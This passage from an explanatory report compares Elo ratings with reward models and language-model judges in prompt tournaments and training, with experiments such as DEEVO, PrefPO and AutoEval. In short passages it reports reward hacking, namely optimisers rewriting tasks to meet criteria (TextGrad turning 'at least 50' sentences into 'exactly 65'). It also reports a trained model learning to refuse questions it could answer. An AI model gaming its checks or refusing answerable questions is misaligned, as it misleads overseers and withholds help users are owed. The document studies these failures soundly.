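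The effect of match order doesn't disappear with more matches if the step size, K, stays the same. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, show that the ratings keep fluctuating and that even their long-run average is generally a slightly biased estimate of the true strengths. The average predicted win rate is still correct, and smaller steps lower the upper limit on the bias. If the steps shrink suitably over time, the ratings converge to the batch fit, though small steps take longer to get there. In the experiments on Arena data in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, the largest step size removed the bias in predicted win rates fastest but had the highest loss. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models on the data only once, so the order of the examples can influence their final weights too.

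Rewards, like ratings, have no natural zero, because adding a constant to all of them changes no prediction. Data sets for reward models also usually compare answers only to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for each prompt without changing the predictions for those comparisons. Each prompt is in effect a separate rating pool. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, we can't conclude from the verdicts that the first answer is better. The network still puts both on one scale, but how their scores compare depends on how it generalises.

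Comparisons between answers to different prompts would connect these pools. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, which should make the differences easier for annotators to spot.

### One rating for several prompts

An Elo rating combines the results of a competitor, such as a chatbot or a prompt, over many tasks. A reward model scores one answer to one task, so a developer who wants to compare two systems has to average their rewards first. The two methods can put different systems first, because Elo compares the systems on each task before combining the results.

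Suppose systems A and B answer three equally likely prompts. A reward model that has learned the judge's preferences exactly scores A's answer 4 points higher than B's on the first prompt and 1.1 points lower on each of the other two.

| Prompt | A's reward minus B's | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | 98.2% |
| Second | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Third | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Average | +0.6 | 49.4% |

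A's mean reward is 0.6 higher than B's. If A had that lead on every prompt, it would win 65% of its matches and its rating would be 104 points above B's. But A wins only 49.4% of them, so over enough matches B's rating ends up about 4 points higher. With the same judge, training that raises the mean reward would favour A, while an evolutionary method that keeps the higher-rated competitor would keep B.

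The rankings differ because the mean of sigmoids is not the sigmoid of the mean. Once A wins nearly every match on the first prompt, a larger lead there hardly raises its win rate but still raises its mean reward proportionally. On the other two prompts, the curve is steeper, and a deficit of 1.1 is enough to reduce A's chance of winning from 50% to 25%. A would therefore win only 49.98% of all matches even if the judge always preferred it on the first prompt.

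In this example, it would take about 26,000 matches for a win rate of 49.4% to be two standard errors below 50%. The disagreement between mean reward and win rate would be easier to detect if A's deficits on the second and third prompts were larger. With deficits of 1.5, A's mean reward would still be higher by 0.33, but A would win only about 45% of matches.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result about hidden context, their term for information that the scoring method doesn't receive. The result covers this example if the prompt is treated as hidden context. When pairs are chosen at random, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average chance of winning against the others, which can differ from ranking them by average value. Tang and colleagues derive the same ranking rule for Elo with uniformly random matchmaking.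 They also show that under other schedules, Elo can put competitors in the wrong order even when a clear true order exists.

Reward models have hidden context too, because developers usually pool the verdicts of many annotators without including who made each one in the network's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users prefer the other content and 20% prefer the Pell Grant information, the other content's reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The difference would be the same even if the grant decided whether those 20% could afford college. So the reward for a single answer can still be an average over the people who judged it.

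The mean reward may not be the better measure in the example with A and B. A match records who won but not by how much, so a lead of 4 means only that the judge preferred A's answer about 98% of the time. A's answer might be far more useful, or it might be slightly better in a way that nearly everyone notices. Lambert reports that Meta tried to capture this difference in Llama 2 by adding a margin to the reward model's loss, which required a larger gap in score when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that its benefits diminished.

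### If only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will choose the same answer under any scoring that preserves their order. They therefore propose a simpler method that labels each answer separately as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six base language models and two data sets, and report that the classifiers are an effective alternative.

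This is a good objection to treating the sigmoid as essential. A reward model can work without being mathematically equivalent to Elo. However, the proposed replacement is still close to a rating. Sun and colleagues interpret the classifier's score as the log-odds that an answer wins a randomly chosen comparison, and Elo with random matchmaking also ranks competitors by how often they win.

The order of rewards is enough for choosing among answers to one prompt, but not for comparing average rewards across prompts. In the example above, if B's reward is 0 on every prompt, A's rewards are 4, −1.1 and −1.1, with a mean of +0.6. Halving all positive rewards keeps every answer in the same order, but A's mean falls to about −0.07, below B's mean of 0. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings such as choosing among sampled answers and contextual bandits, in which a program picks one action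 for each situation.

The classifier also depends on the judge, because it learns how to order answers from annotators' choices. To connect these choices with true quality, Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the better answer at least half of the time and become more reliable as the difference in quality grows. If a judge usually prefers the worse of two answers, the classifier will learn to put that answer first, just as a Bradley-Terry reward model or an Elo table would.

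## What changes when the judge is asked each time instead of being copied into a reward model?

A reward model predicts how its judge would assess new answers, and those predictions can be wrong. The prompt tournament of Nair and colleagues needs no such predictions because a language model judges every match directly. This is the best reason to qualify the claim that such a judge acts as a reward model.

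### The judging gap and the copying gap

Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B by an amount q. The judge's verdicts imply a lead of j for A, and a reward model trained on those verdicts gives A a lead of r. The reward model's error is then

r − q = (j − q) + (r − j)

Asking the judge about every match removes the copying gap, r − j, which is the difference between the reward model and the verdicts it learned from. It doesn't change the judging gap, j − q, which is the difference between the verdicts and true quality.

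For example, suppose a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, and a reward model reproduces the judge's choice 90% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the reward model picks the better answer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs, where the last term covers the judge's wrong choices that the reward model reverses. Asking the judge directly raises this to 80%, and the designer needs a better judge to go higher.

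A reward model can also match the majority's preference more reliably than a single live verdict. If 70% of people prefer A, one randomly chosen voter will pick B 30% of the time, while a reward model trained on many votes can pick A every time.

A designer who wants true answers has to worry that the judge is wrong. If the goal is instead to please the people who vote, their votes define success, and the main concern is how accurately a reward model copies their judgments.

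### Answers unlike the training data

The gap between the judge and the reward model tends to grow during training. Developers usually train a reward model on answers from an early version of the language model, which then learns to write different ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward model as becoming "stale".

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" compared a copied judge with a live one on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as both judges. The copied version used a reward model trained on the judge's preferences. In the live version, the judge rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gave each number. Human evaluators preferred the live version's summaries 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 Elo points. This suggests that copying the judge made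 the summaries worse, but rating one summary is a different task from comparing two, which may explain part of the lead.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference on RM-Bench, a test in which an answer's style can distract from its content. A reward model trained on about 6,800 human comparisons chose correctly in 87.2% of the easy pairs but only 44.9% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, got 94.0% and 78.9% as a live judge. The reward model was not a copy of DeepSeek-R1, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between the two judges. But the reward model's accuracy also fell as the estimated distance between a pair and its training data grew.

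A reward can be more reliable than this. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers calibrated a judge in advance, then checked its scores on the 25,600 answers that a small language model produced in each training run. The paper reports that the average reward never rose above the language model's true accuracy, which the researchers could measure because the questions had known answers.

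### What a live judge leaves in place

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how far the judging gap alone can distort what a model learns. Across 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. In the runs with a language-model judge, the judge assessed every answer directly, without a reward model.

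One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was slightly less confident about the capitals of former states. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct for the Roman Republic. Because the judge was too lenient at its normal setting, Yue and Vance also tested a strict version, with a threshold above 0.98, that accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. This version rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former states. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

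To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts of another strict judge and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when Yue and Vance marked all 12 answers as accepted, 85% when they marked four as rejected, and 97% when they marked all 12 as rejected.

The trained model also refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. Using a live judge avoids copying errors only for the answers it judges. On new questions, the trained model has to generalise from past verdicts, much as a reward model does. Errors about a whole category spread to new questions in this way, but errors about single answers mostly did not.

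These models learned from accepted and rejected answers, not from Elo ratings, so the percentages may not apply to a prompt tournament. A tournament still shares the basic risk, because the judge evaluates the prompts on a sample of tasks and people then use the winner on others.

### AutoEval: a reward model that votes

Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, has moved in the opposite direction and copied its live judges. Its rankings normally come from visitors' votes, which take days to collect for a new model. In AutoEval, which it introduced in 2026, a reward model trained on millions of those votes casts votes in people's place. Arena describes four steps:

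1. It samples real prompts from the live site, along with the answers that two models gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompt, and its answer replaces one of the two.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote. If the new answer scores one point higher, for example, the new model gets 0.73 of a win and its opponent gets 0.27.
4. Arena combines these votes with people's votes on other models and calculates a score with its usual ranking method.

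In Elo's formula, the match score S can be a fraction such as 0.73 as well as 1, so the same rating system can run on a judge's live verdicts or on a reward model's predictions of them.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most scores fell within the live scores' margins of error. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when their live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when the gap was more than 15. This is impressive because a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of matches.

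A high rank correlation can still hide errors among close competitors. If a system ranked 40 models and swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list, the correlation would be 0.996. Close competitors are common at the top. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a mid-October text ranking in which the leader was 18 points ahead, but the next nine models were within 13 points of each other. Only 2 of the 36 pairs among those nine differed by more than 10 points. Live votes can't reliably separate most of these models either, and Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

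Arena also reports that its reward model predicts human votes 8–10% more accurately than language-model judges from the Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families. Here the reward model does better than the live judges because it is a copy of Arena's visitors, whose preferences Arena wants to know. A language model that has never learned from their votes has its own judging gap.

All these figures come from Arena, which has a commercial interest in them. LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, said it earned its revenue from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses. The figures also come from ranking finished models, so they don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to raise this reward model's scores.

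### Ranking models and training them

In an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), some of Chatbot Arena's researchers tested what makes a reward model useful in training. They built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from two sets of data. The human-preference set has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. The correctness set has 2,555 prompts from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, with 32 answers to each that a program can check.

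The two sets measure different things. A simple rule that favours longer answers agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, better than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment. On the correctness set, it picked the right answer only 46% of the time.

For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the nine reward models scored every answer. For each prompt, a reward model's top answer became the preferred one, and an answer at a randomly chosen lower rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices, and entered the trained models in Chatbot Arena without revealing which was which. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

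| Reward model | Agreement with human votes | Rank correlation across 20 models | Arena score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
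| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine produced no improvement over the original model. Agreement with individual votes was the best predictor of success, with a correlation of about 0.71 with the final score, based on the figures in the table. Rank correlation had a close to zero correlation with the final score. Skywork-Gemma-27B was the best of the nine at ranking other companies' models but the worst at predicting individual votes, and training on its choices didn't help.

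Ranking is easier because errors cancel out over many matches. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60% of matches, and a reward model agrees with each vote 57% of the time, whichever model won. It will pick A in 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 51.4% of matches. Over 10,000 matches this is nearly three standard errors above half, so A will almost certainly come first. But if the same reward model chooses the training examples, it labels the wrong answer as better 43% of the time. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' shorter account of the study, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose one for evaluation. AutoEval's figure of 0.98 is a rank correlation, so it is poor evidence that Arena's reward model would train good systems. Its reported lead in predicting human votes is more relevant.

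Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. However, they tested only nine reward models, one base model and one training method, which learns from a fixed set of answers. Methods that keep generating new answers may widen the copying gap more.

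Later studies suggest that a reward model's accuracy is a less dependable guide to training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results also depend on how well the reward model matches the language model it trains. Among eight strong, well-matched reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score gave the best result with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares training results from 17 reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in those results, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons. The accuracy of their verdicts predicted training results only weakly, but a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one data set.

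A judge also has to tell answers apart. Some training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if they all get the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often these ties occur, separately from the judge's accuracy.

### Cost, speed and correction

Live judging is slow. Xu and colleagues needed 107 seconds to assess 2,985 pairs with their reward model and 1,113 seconds with DeepSeek-R1. Much of the difference came from their connection to DeepSeek-R1, which handled 200 requests a minute, so the gap would vary with the connection. Their main training runs involved more than 110,000 comparisons. People would have needed almost two months to judge that many at the rate Frick and colleagues collected votes. Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as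 much as human ones.

Xu and colleagues propose using the reward model for familiar pairs and the live judge only for uncertain ones. On a general benchmark, sending 9.2% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, while sending the same number chosen at random raised it only to 87.5%. The live judge alone reached 92.3%. The benefit in training was smaller. With 18.3% of comparisons going to the judge, the trained model's win rate on a test of difficult prompts rose from 28.1% to 29.8%.

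Human taste changes too. Arena calls it "a moving target" and says that a reward model has to learn from recent votes without losing the breadth of older ones. Votes from a live crowd automatically reflect changes in its taste, but the verdicts of a language model asked about each match do not. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with people as the cases it assesses change. Asking such a judge about every match keeps the results consistent with its own preferences but does not keep them in line with those of the people it stands in for.

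A live language-model judge is easier to correct than a reward model because the designer can rewrite its instructions, and the change takes effect in the next match. *PromptOps* automates this with a system that decides when to revise the instructions and which feedback records to use. To correct a reward model, developers usually must collect new verdicts and retrain it. Some do this repeatedly, using the latest answers from the model being trained, but *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of programs that operate computer interfaces, still lists reliable judging under prolonged optimisation as an open problem.

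Either kind of correction requires someone to notice the error first. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a category of answers disappeared, and this could not be seen from overall accuracy or the number of refusals. Correcting the judge mid-tournament also leaves ratings that mix old and new verdicts, unless the designer has the corrected judge decide the earlier matches again.

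## What serves as the fitness function when a language model judges every match?

Nair and colleagues at Amazon call their prompt tournament DEEVO (debate-driven evolutionary prompt optimisation). Its fitness function is the chance that a language model judge prefers a prompt's answers to those of other prompts, so the judge's preferences determine which prompts survive.

### One generation of DEEVO

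The tournament starts with ten randomly generated prompts, each rated 1000, and runs for five generations. In the main experiments, Nair and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, for every role. Each generation has eight steps:

1. The program pairs the prompts at random and picks one task input for each pair, such as a conversation with a customer of a clothing shop.
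2. The language model answers the input twice, once with each prompt.
3. Two copies of the model debate the answers. Each has instructions to stay loyal to one answer, and they make opening statements followed by three rounds of rebuttals.
4. The model reads the debate and declares a winner.
5. The program updates both ratings with Elo's formula.
6. In crossover, the model uses the debate to write a new prompt that combines the strengths of both, taking more from the winner.
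7. In mutation, which happens with a probability of 0.4, the model adds, rewrites, removes or rearranges instructions in the new prompt.
8. The program selects the next generation. A quota reserves some places for new prompts, which enter at 1000, and the highest-rated prompts take the rest.

The quota is there because Elo needs many matches to rate a newcomer accurately, while the ratings of older prompts can become "sticky".

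A judgment of value enters at step 4. Random pairing favours no prompt, the debaters defend whichever answer they are given, and the Elo update accepts any verdict. The fitness of a prompt p can be written as

F(p) = the average, over opponents q and inputs x, of P(the judge prefers p's answer to x over q's)

With enough randomly paired matches, Elo would rank a fixed set of prompts by F. If the judge favored rhyming answers, prompts that asked for rhymes would rise in the ranking.

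The model's judgments also affect steps 6 and 7, where it chooses which instructions to keep and how to improve them. These changes are provisional, and a new prompt can still lose its next match.

Nair and colleagues published one debate from ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations with an answer key. The debaters discussed whether the recommended next step suited the customer's question about a Tommy Hilfiger shirt, but they spent more time on whether a flexible or a structured answer would serve the customer better. Both rebuttal summaries favoured the structured one. The optimised prompt for ABCD requires seven labelled sections, including one with talking points for building rapport, which can't make an answer match the key. The debate illustrates how a judge can apply criteria that nobody gave it, though one debate doesn't prove that a preference for structure shaped this prompt.

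### Twenty-five verdicts

Ten prompts play five matches per generation, or 25 in the whole run. A prompt that survives every generation plays only five matches.

In the first generation, all the prompts start with a rating of 1000. If K is 32, the five winners rise to 1016 and the five losers fall to 984, while five new prompts enter at 1000. The ten highest-rated prompts are then the winners and the newcomers, so every loser drops out after one match on one input. The same prompts survive for any positive K, so at this stage the ratings add no information beyond the judge's verdicts.

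One match is also weak evidence of which prompt is better. Suppose prompt A answers 84% of inputs correctly and prompt B 74%, and their mistakes are independent. On about two thirds of inputs, both answers are right or both are wrong. A judge that always picked the correct answer when there was only one, and otherwise chose at random, would pick A in only 55% of matches.

The average rating would rise over the generations even if the judge picked winners at random. In the example above, it goes from 1000 to 1008 after the first selection, because the losers leave and new prompts, which haven't played yet, replace them at 1000. Nair and colleagues report such a rise and interpret it as improvement in the prompts, but accuracy on questions with known answers is much better evidence of improvement.

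### Results with an answer key

On ABCD, the model was 83.7% accurate with the prompts DEEVO selected, compared with 68.5% without an optimised prompt and 74.5% with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks it to reason step by step. Self-supervised prompt optimisation (SPO), which also relies on a language-model judge instead of an answer key, reached 77.3%. On BBH-Navigate, where the task is to work out whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, DEEVO scored 97.0 and SPO 97.2 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The model scored 91.3 without optimisation.

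DEEVO also beat PromptBreeder, an evolutionary method that scores prompts against known answers. PromptBreeder got 96.3 on BBH-Navigate but only 49.1% on ABCD, almost 20 points below the result with no optimisation. This low score suggests PromptBreeder was badly suited to the task or its settings, so the result is poor evidence that a judge is better than an answer key.

Nair and colleagues also replaced the debate with a judge that compares two answers in a single pass. Accuracy on ABCD fell from 83.7% to 74.1%, about what chain-of-thought prompting achieved without a tournament. The Elo formula was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the drop. The change in verdicts may not explain all of it either, because crossover normally uses the debate transcript, and removing the debate also removes advice about how to write the next prompt.

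The ratings were only weakly correlated with accuracy, at 0.137 for average Elo and 0.156 for maximum Elo, both statistically significant. The larger correlation accounts for about 2.4% of the variation. This may understate how useful the ratings are, because Nair and colleagues used a point-biserial correlation, which compares a number with a yes-or-no outcome. If that outcome was whether each prediction was correct, much of the variation would come from the difficulty of the questions. At an accuracy of about 80%, a rating one standard deviation higher would then go with about six more correct answers per hundred. This would be useful, but not enough to make Elo "a reliable proxy for a ground truth fitness function", as they describe it.

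On BBH-Navigate, the top prompt's rating and its F1 score on test questions rose together over the five generations. This is encouraging, but both could rise because the model kept rewriting the prompts, even if the ratings were a poor way to choose among them. A version in which prompts survived at random would help separate these explanations. The reported ablations (tests that change one part of a system) replaced the language model or the judge but kept selection by Elo.

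### Results without an answer key

For open-ended tasks, Nair and colleagues used the writing, roleplay and humanities questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots. DEEVO's answers beat SPO's in 66.7% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the category and the language model. They beat the answers from DEEVO without debate in 81.7% to 95% of comparisons.

A language model judged these comparisons too. Nair and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in half of the trials, which guards against a judge that favours whichever answer comes first. Swapping doesn't protect against preferences that the tournament judge and the test judge share. If both judges rate vivid detail more highly than readers do, a prompt that calls for vivid detail will survive the tournament and then win the test. The published writing prompt does call for "vivid sensory details". That may well be good advice, but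 these win rates can't show whether it is without readers or some other independent measure.

### Who decides the match in similar systems

Two newer methods also optimise prompts through matches. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare the answers that two prompts produce. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) does the same but rewrites the losing prompt after each match. Two methods from 2024 applied Elo to reinforcement learning before DEEVO did. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), people compared video clips of simulated cars and robots, while Ju and colleagues compared recorded Atari games.

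| Method | Competitors | Who or what decides the match | How results become a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEVO (Nair and colleagues) | Prompts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after a debate | Elo |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer (Wu and colleagues) | Prompts | Llama 3.3, or Claude 4.5 Sonnet in some tests | Number of opponents beaten in most of their matches |
| PrefPO (Singhal and colleagues) | Prompts | Usually GPT-5, using written criteria | No score during the search; Elo in one version |
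| REvolve (Hazra and colleagues) | Trained driving and movement programs | Human volunteers | Elo |
| Elo-rated sequence rewards (Ju and colleagues) | Recorded runs of a game-playing agent | A rule written by the researchers | Elo |

The Prompt Duel Optimizer offers the cleanest test of the judge's influence, because Wu and colleagues changed the judge but kept the same search method and 20 prompts. With an "oracle" judge that always chose the prompt with the higher known accuracy, the best prompt was in the lead by round 4. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the leading prompt reached about second place in known accuracy on two reasoning tasks, Tracking-7 and Web of Lies. On Geometric, where the task is to identify shapes from drawing commands, the leading prompt stayed between sixth and eighth.

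These results track how well Llama recognises correct answers. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama chose correctly in 89% of cases on Tracking-7, 85% on Web of Lies and 59% on Geometric, where guessing would give 50%. In the main experiment, the prompt Llama chose for Geometric scored 59.8% on test questions, while a prompt chosen from the same candidates using an answer key scored 71.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised the correct answer 87% of the time on this task, and the search found better prompts with it as the judge.

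Even with Llama as the judge, the Prompt Duel Optimizer was the best of the methods that don't use labels (known correct answers) on 13 of 16 tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm "optimizes for the judge's notion of quality rather than the true task metric". It doesn't use Elo, so dependence on a judge isn't unique to Elo.

### Does the rating help?

PrefPO tested whether Elo improves on random pairing. The standard version draws two prompts at random. The Elo version starts every prompt at 1500, sets K at 32 and always matches the two highest-rated prompts. Singhal and colleagues used both to improve 148 prompts with requirements a program could check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Random pairing produced a prompt that met all its requirements in 20 out of 20 runs for 82.4% of the tasks, compared with 81.1% for Elo. Singhal and colleagues suspect that one verdict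 per match carries too little information for a meaningful ranking.

The PrefPO paper compared the effects of a stronger judge and a stronger optimiser, the model that rewrites the losing prompt. Starting from a setup with GPT-4o in both roles, replacing the judge with GPT-5 improved the results by 6.1%, and replacing the optimiser improved them by 11.5%. PrefPO is a different system from DEEVO, but its results make it plausible that much of DEEVO's gain comes from rewriting prompts and less from the ratings.

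PrefPO can run with or without labels. On nine reasoning tasks, its prompts averaged 87.5% when the judge saw the correct answers and 83.9% when it didn't, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o without optimisation. The 83.9% result still depended on labels, because Singhal and colleagues chose the final prompt by its accuracy on a separate set of labelled questions. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, which GPT-5 itself found difficult, giving a judge without labels more examples did not improve the result. Singhal and colleagues think the judge couldn't reliably tell which answers were better.

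Written criteria don't remove the problem of bad incentives either. Singhal and colleagues looked for "prompt hacking", where an optimised prompt changes the task to make the criteria easier to meet. For example, a competing method called TextGrad changed a requirement for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A language model flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts for such changes and 86% of TextGrad's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the difference between the two methods is more reliable than either percentage.

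### People and written rules as judges

In REvolve, GPT-4 writes reward functions as code, and the researchers train a driving or movement program on each one. Volunteers watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and choose the better behaviour. Elo turns their choices into fitness scores, which determine the reward functions that GPT-4 modifies or combines next. Each generation has 16 reward functions and ten volunteers, who each judge 20 pairs.

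Hazra and colleagues write that people "serve as fitness functions" and that Elo avoids training a separate reward model. This is more precise than saying Elo removes the fitness function, because it identifies who supplies the preferences. As in the Capture the Flag experiment, the agents still learn from reward functions, and the ratings are used only to select which ones to keep.

Hazra and colleagues recruited new volunteers for the final comparison, which guards against success that depends on the tastes of the original ten. In driving, REvolve's best program was rated 1575. A version that replaced human feedback with automatic statistics and a hand-written fitness score was rated 1529, and a program trained on an expert's reward function was rated 1397. The human feedback also included comments to GPT-4 about what people liked and disliked in each clip, so the 46-point gap between the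 first two can't all be attributed to people's choices of winner.

Ju and colleagues used a fixed rule as the judge in Pong and varied the scale of the Elo ratings a hundredfold. This affected how fast and how steadily the agent learned, but game length still settled between 2,100 and 2,400 steps. They conclude that the rating scale doesn't change the learned strategy as long as the preferences stay the same. In this experiment, the researchers' rule for choosing winners affected the strategy more than the rating formula's settings did.

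### The case for judged tournaments

DEEVO needs no labelled answers or training run, and the same debate procedure works for customer service, navigation puzzles and creative writing. This is a considerable advantage for a company that needs a usable prompt before it has labelled data.

The gains on ABCD and BBH-Navigate also count in its favour. DEEVO chose prompts without an answer key, but they did well when Nair and colleagues tested them against one. The 15-point improvement over the unoptimised model on ABCD would be hard to explain if the judge had rewarded only style. Wu and colleagues used questions with written reference answers, and had five language models, including the original judge, score answers from their prompts and from SPO's. All five gave their method the higher average, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale. In a small check with 20 examples and ten people,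 the people's choices agreed with the original judge's scores 87% of the time on average. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

These results show that a judge can be a good fitness function, especially for a task it can solve itself. The model scored 91.3 on BBH-Navigate without optimisation, so it could often work out which answer was correct. Anthropic had already trained this ability into the model, so the tournament's designer did not need to train a new evaluator.

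A letter of condolence has no answer key to show when the judge's preferences differ from the reader's. Nair and colleagues warn that models "develop their own implicit evaluation criteria" without human involvement, which can lead prompts away from what a business wants. They suggest adding human feedback to the debate or to the fitness evaluation, so that people help decide which answers win.

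## Do judged ratings follow the truth where the truth can be checked?

For some tasks, researchers can check the judge's decision by looking up the right answer, running the winning program or doing an experiment. Groups working on scientific hypotheses, optimisation software and debates about short stories have done this, and each found some sign that high ratings go with better results. It is harder to tell how far to trust the ratings at the very top of a pool, or on questions that nobody can answer yet.

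### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist is a Google system that proposes research hypotheses. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and several agents, all based on the language model Gemini, search the literature and write, criticise and improve hypotheses. Google introduced the system in February 2025. Fifteen months later, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) described it in a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*.

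The ranking agent runs an Elo tournament, which Google DeepMind (2026) calls the "idea tournament". A new hypothesis enters with a rating of 1200. The agent tends to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritises new ones and those near the top. Gemini compares lower-rated hypotheses in a single pass, but for the highest-rated ones it simulates a debate between scientists before it picks a winner. Another agent summarises why hypotheses have been winning and losing, and the agents that write new ones receive this summary. No experiment takes place during the tournament, so every match has a judged result.

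Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten periods to measure how ratings changed across 203 research goals. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten were much higher for late hypotheses than for early ones. On 15 goals written by biomedical experts, they also entered the experts' best guesses and the answers of five other language models into the tournament. Co-Scientist eventually overtook the other models. These results show that the system gets better at winning its own tournament, but they can't show that its hypotheses become truer. The agents see the judge's past reasons when they write new hypotheses, so they may simply be matching what the judge rates highly.

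The Co-Scientist team therefore also tested the system on questions with known answers. They used GPQA diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and gave the system each question as a research goal. They then grouped its answers by Elo rating and calculated each group's accuracy. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

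That figure reflects two abilities, writing correct answers and choosing among them. If 70% of the answers to a typical question were already correct, a random choice would score 70%, and the tournament would have added only 8.4 points. The upward trend is better evidence that the ratings contain information about correctness, but its strength is hard to interpret because each question had its own pool of answers.

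### Experts and laboratories

For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. It also got the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues write that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings.

The agreement is weak because Co-Scientist's average rank is less than half a standard error better than chance. Experts who ranked the four systems at random would give each an average of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals. If there were no ties, the other three systems averaged 2.55. Four language models acting as judges, two from Google and two from OpenAI, also ranked Co-Scientist first. Gottweis and colleagues say that evaluations this small can't support reliable conclusions, and that the experts'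 assessments are subjective and not "objective ground truth". They also call Co-Scientist's improvement on the experts' best guesses a preliminary finding, since the only evidence for it was a higher Elo rating.

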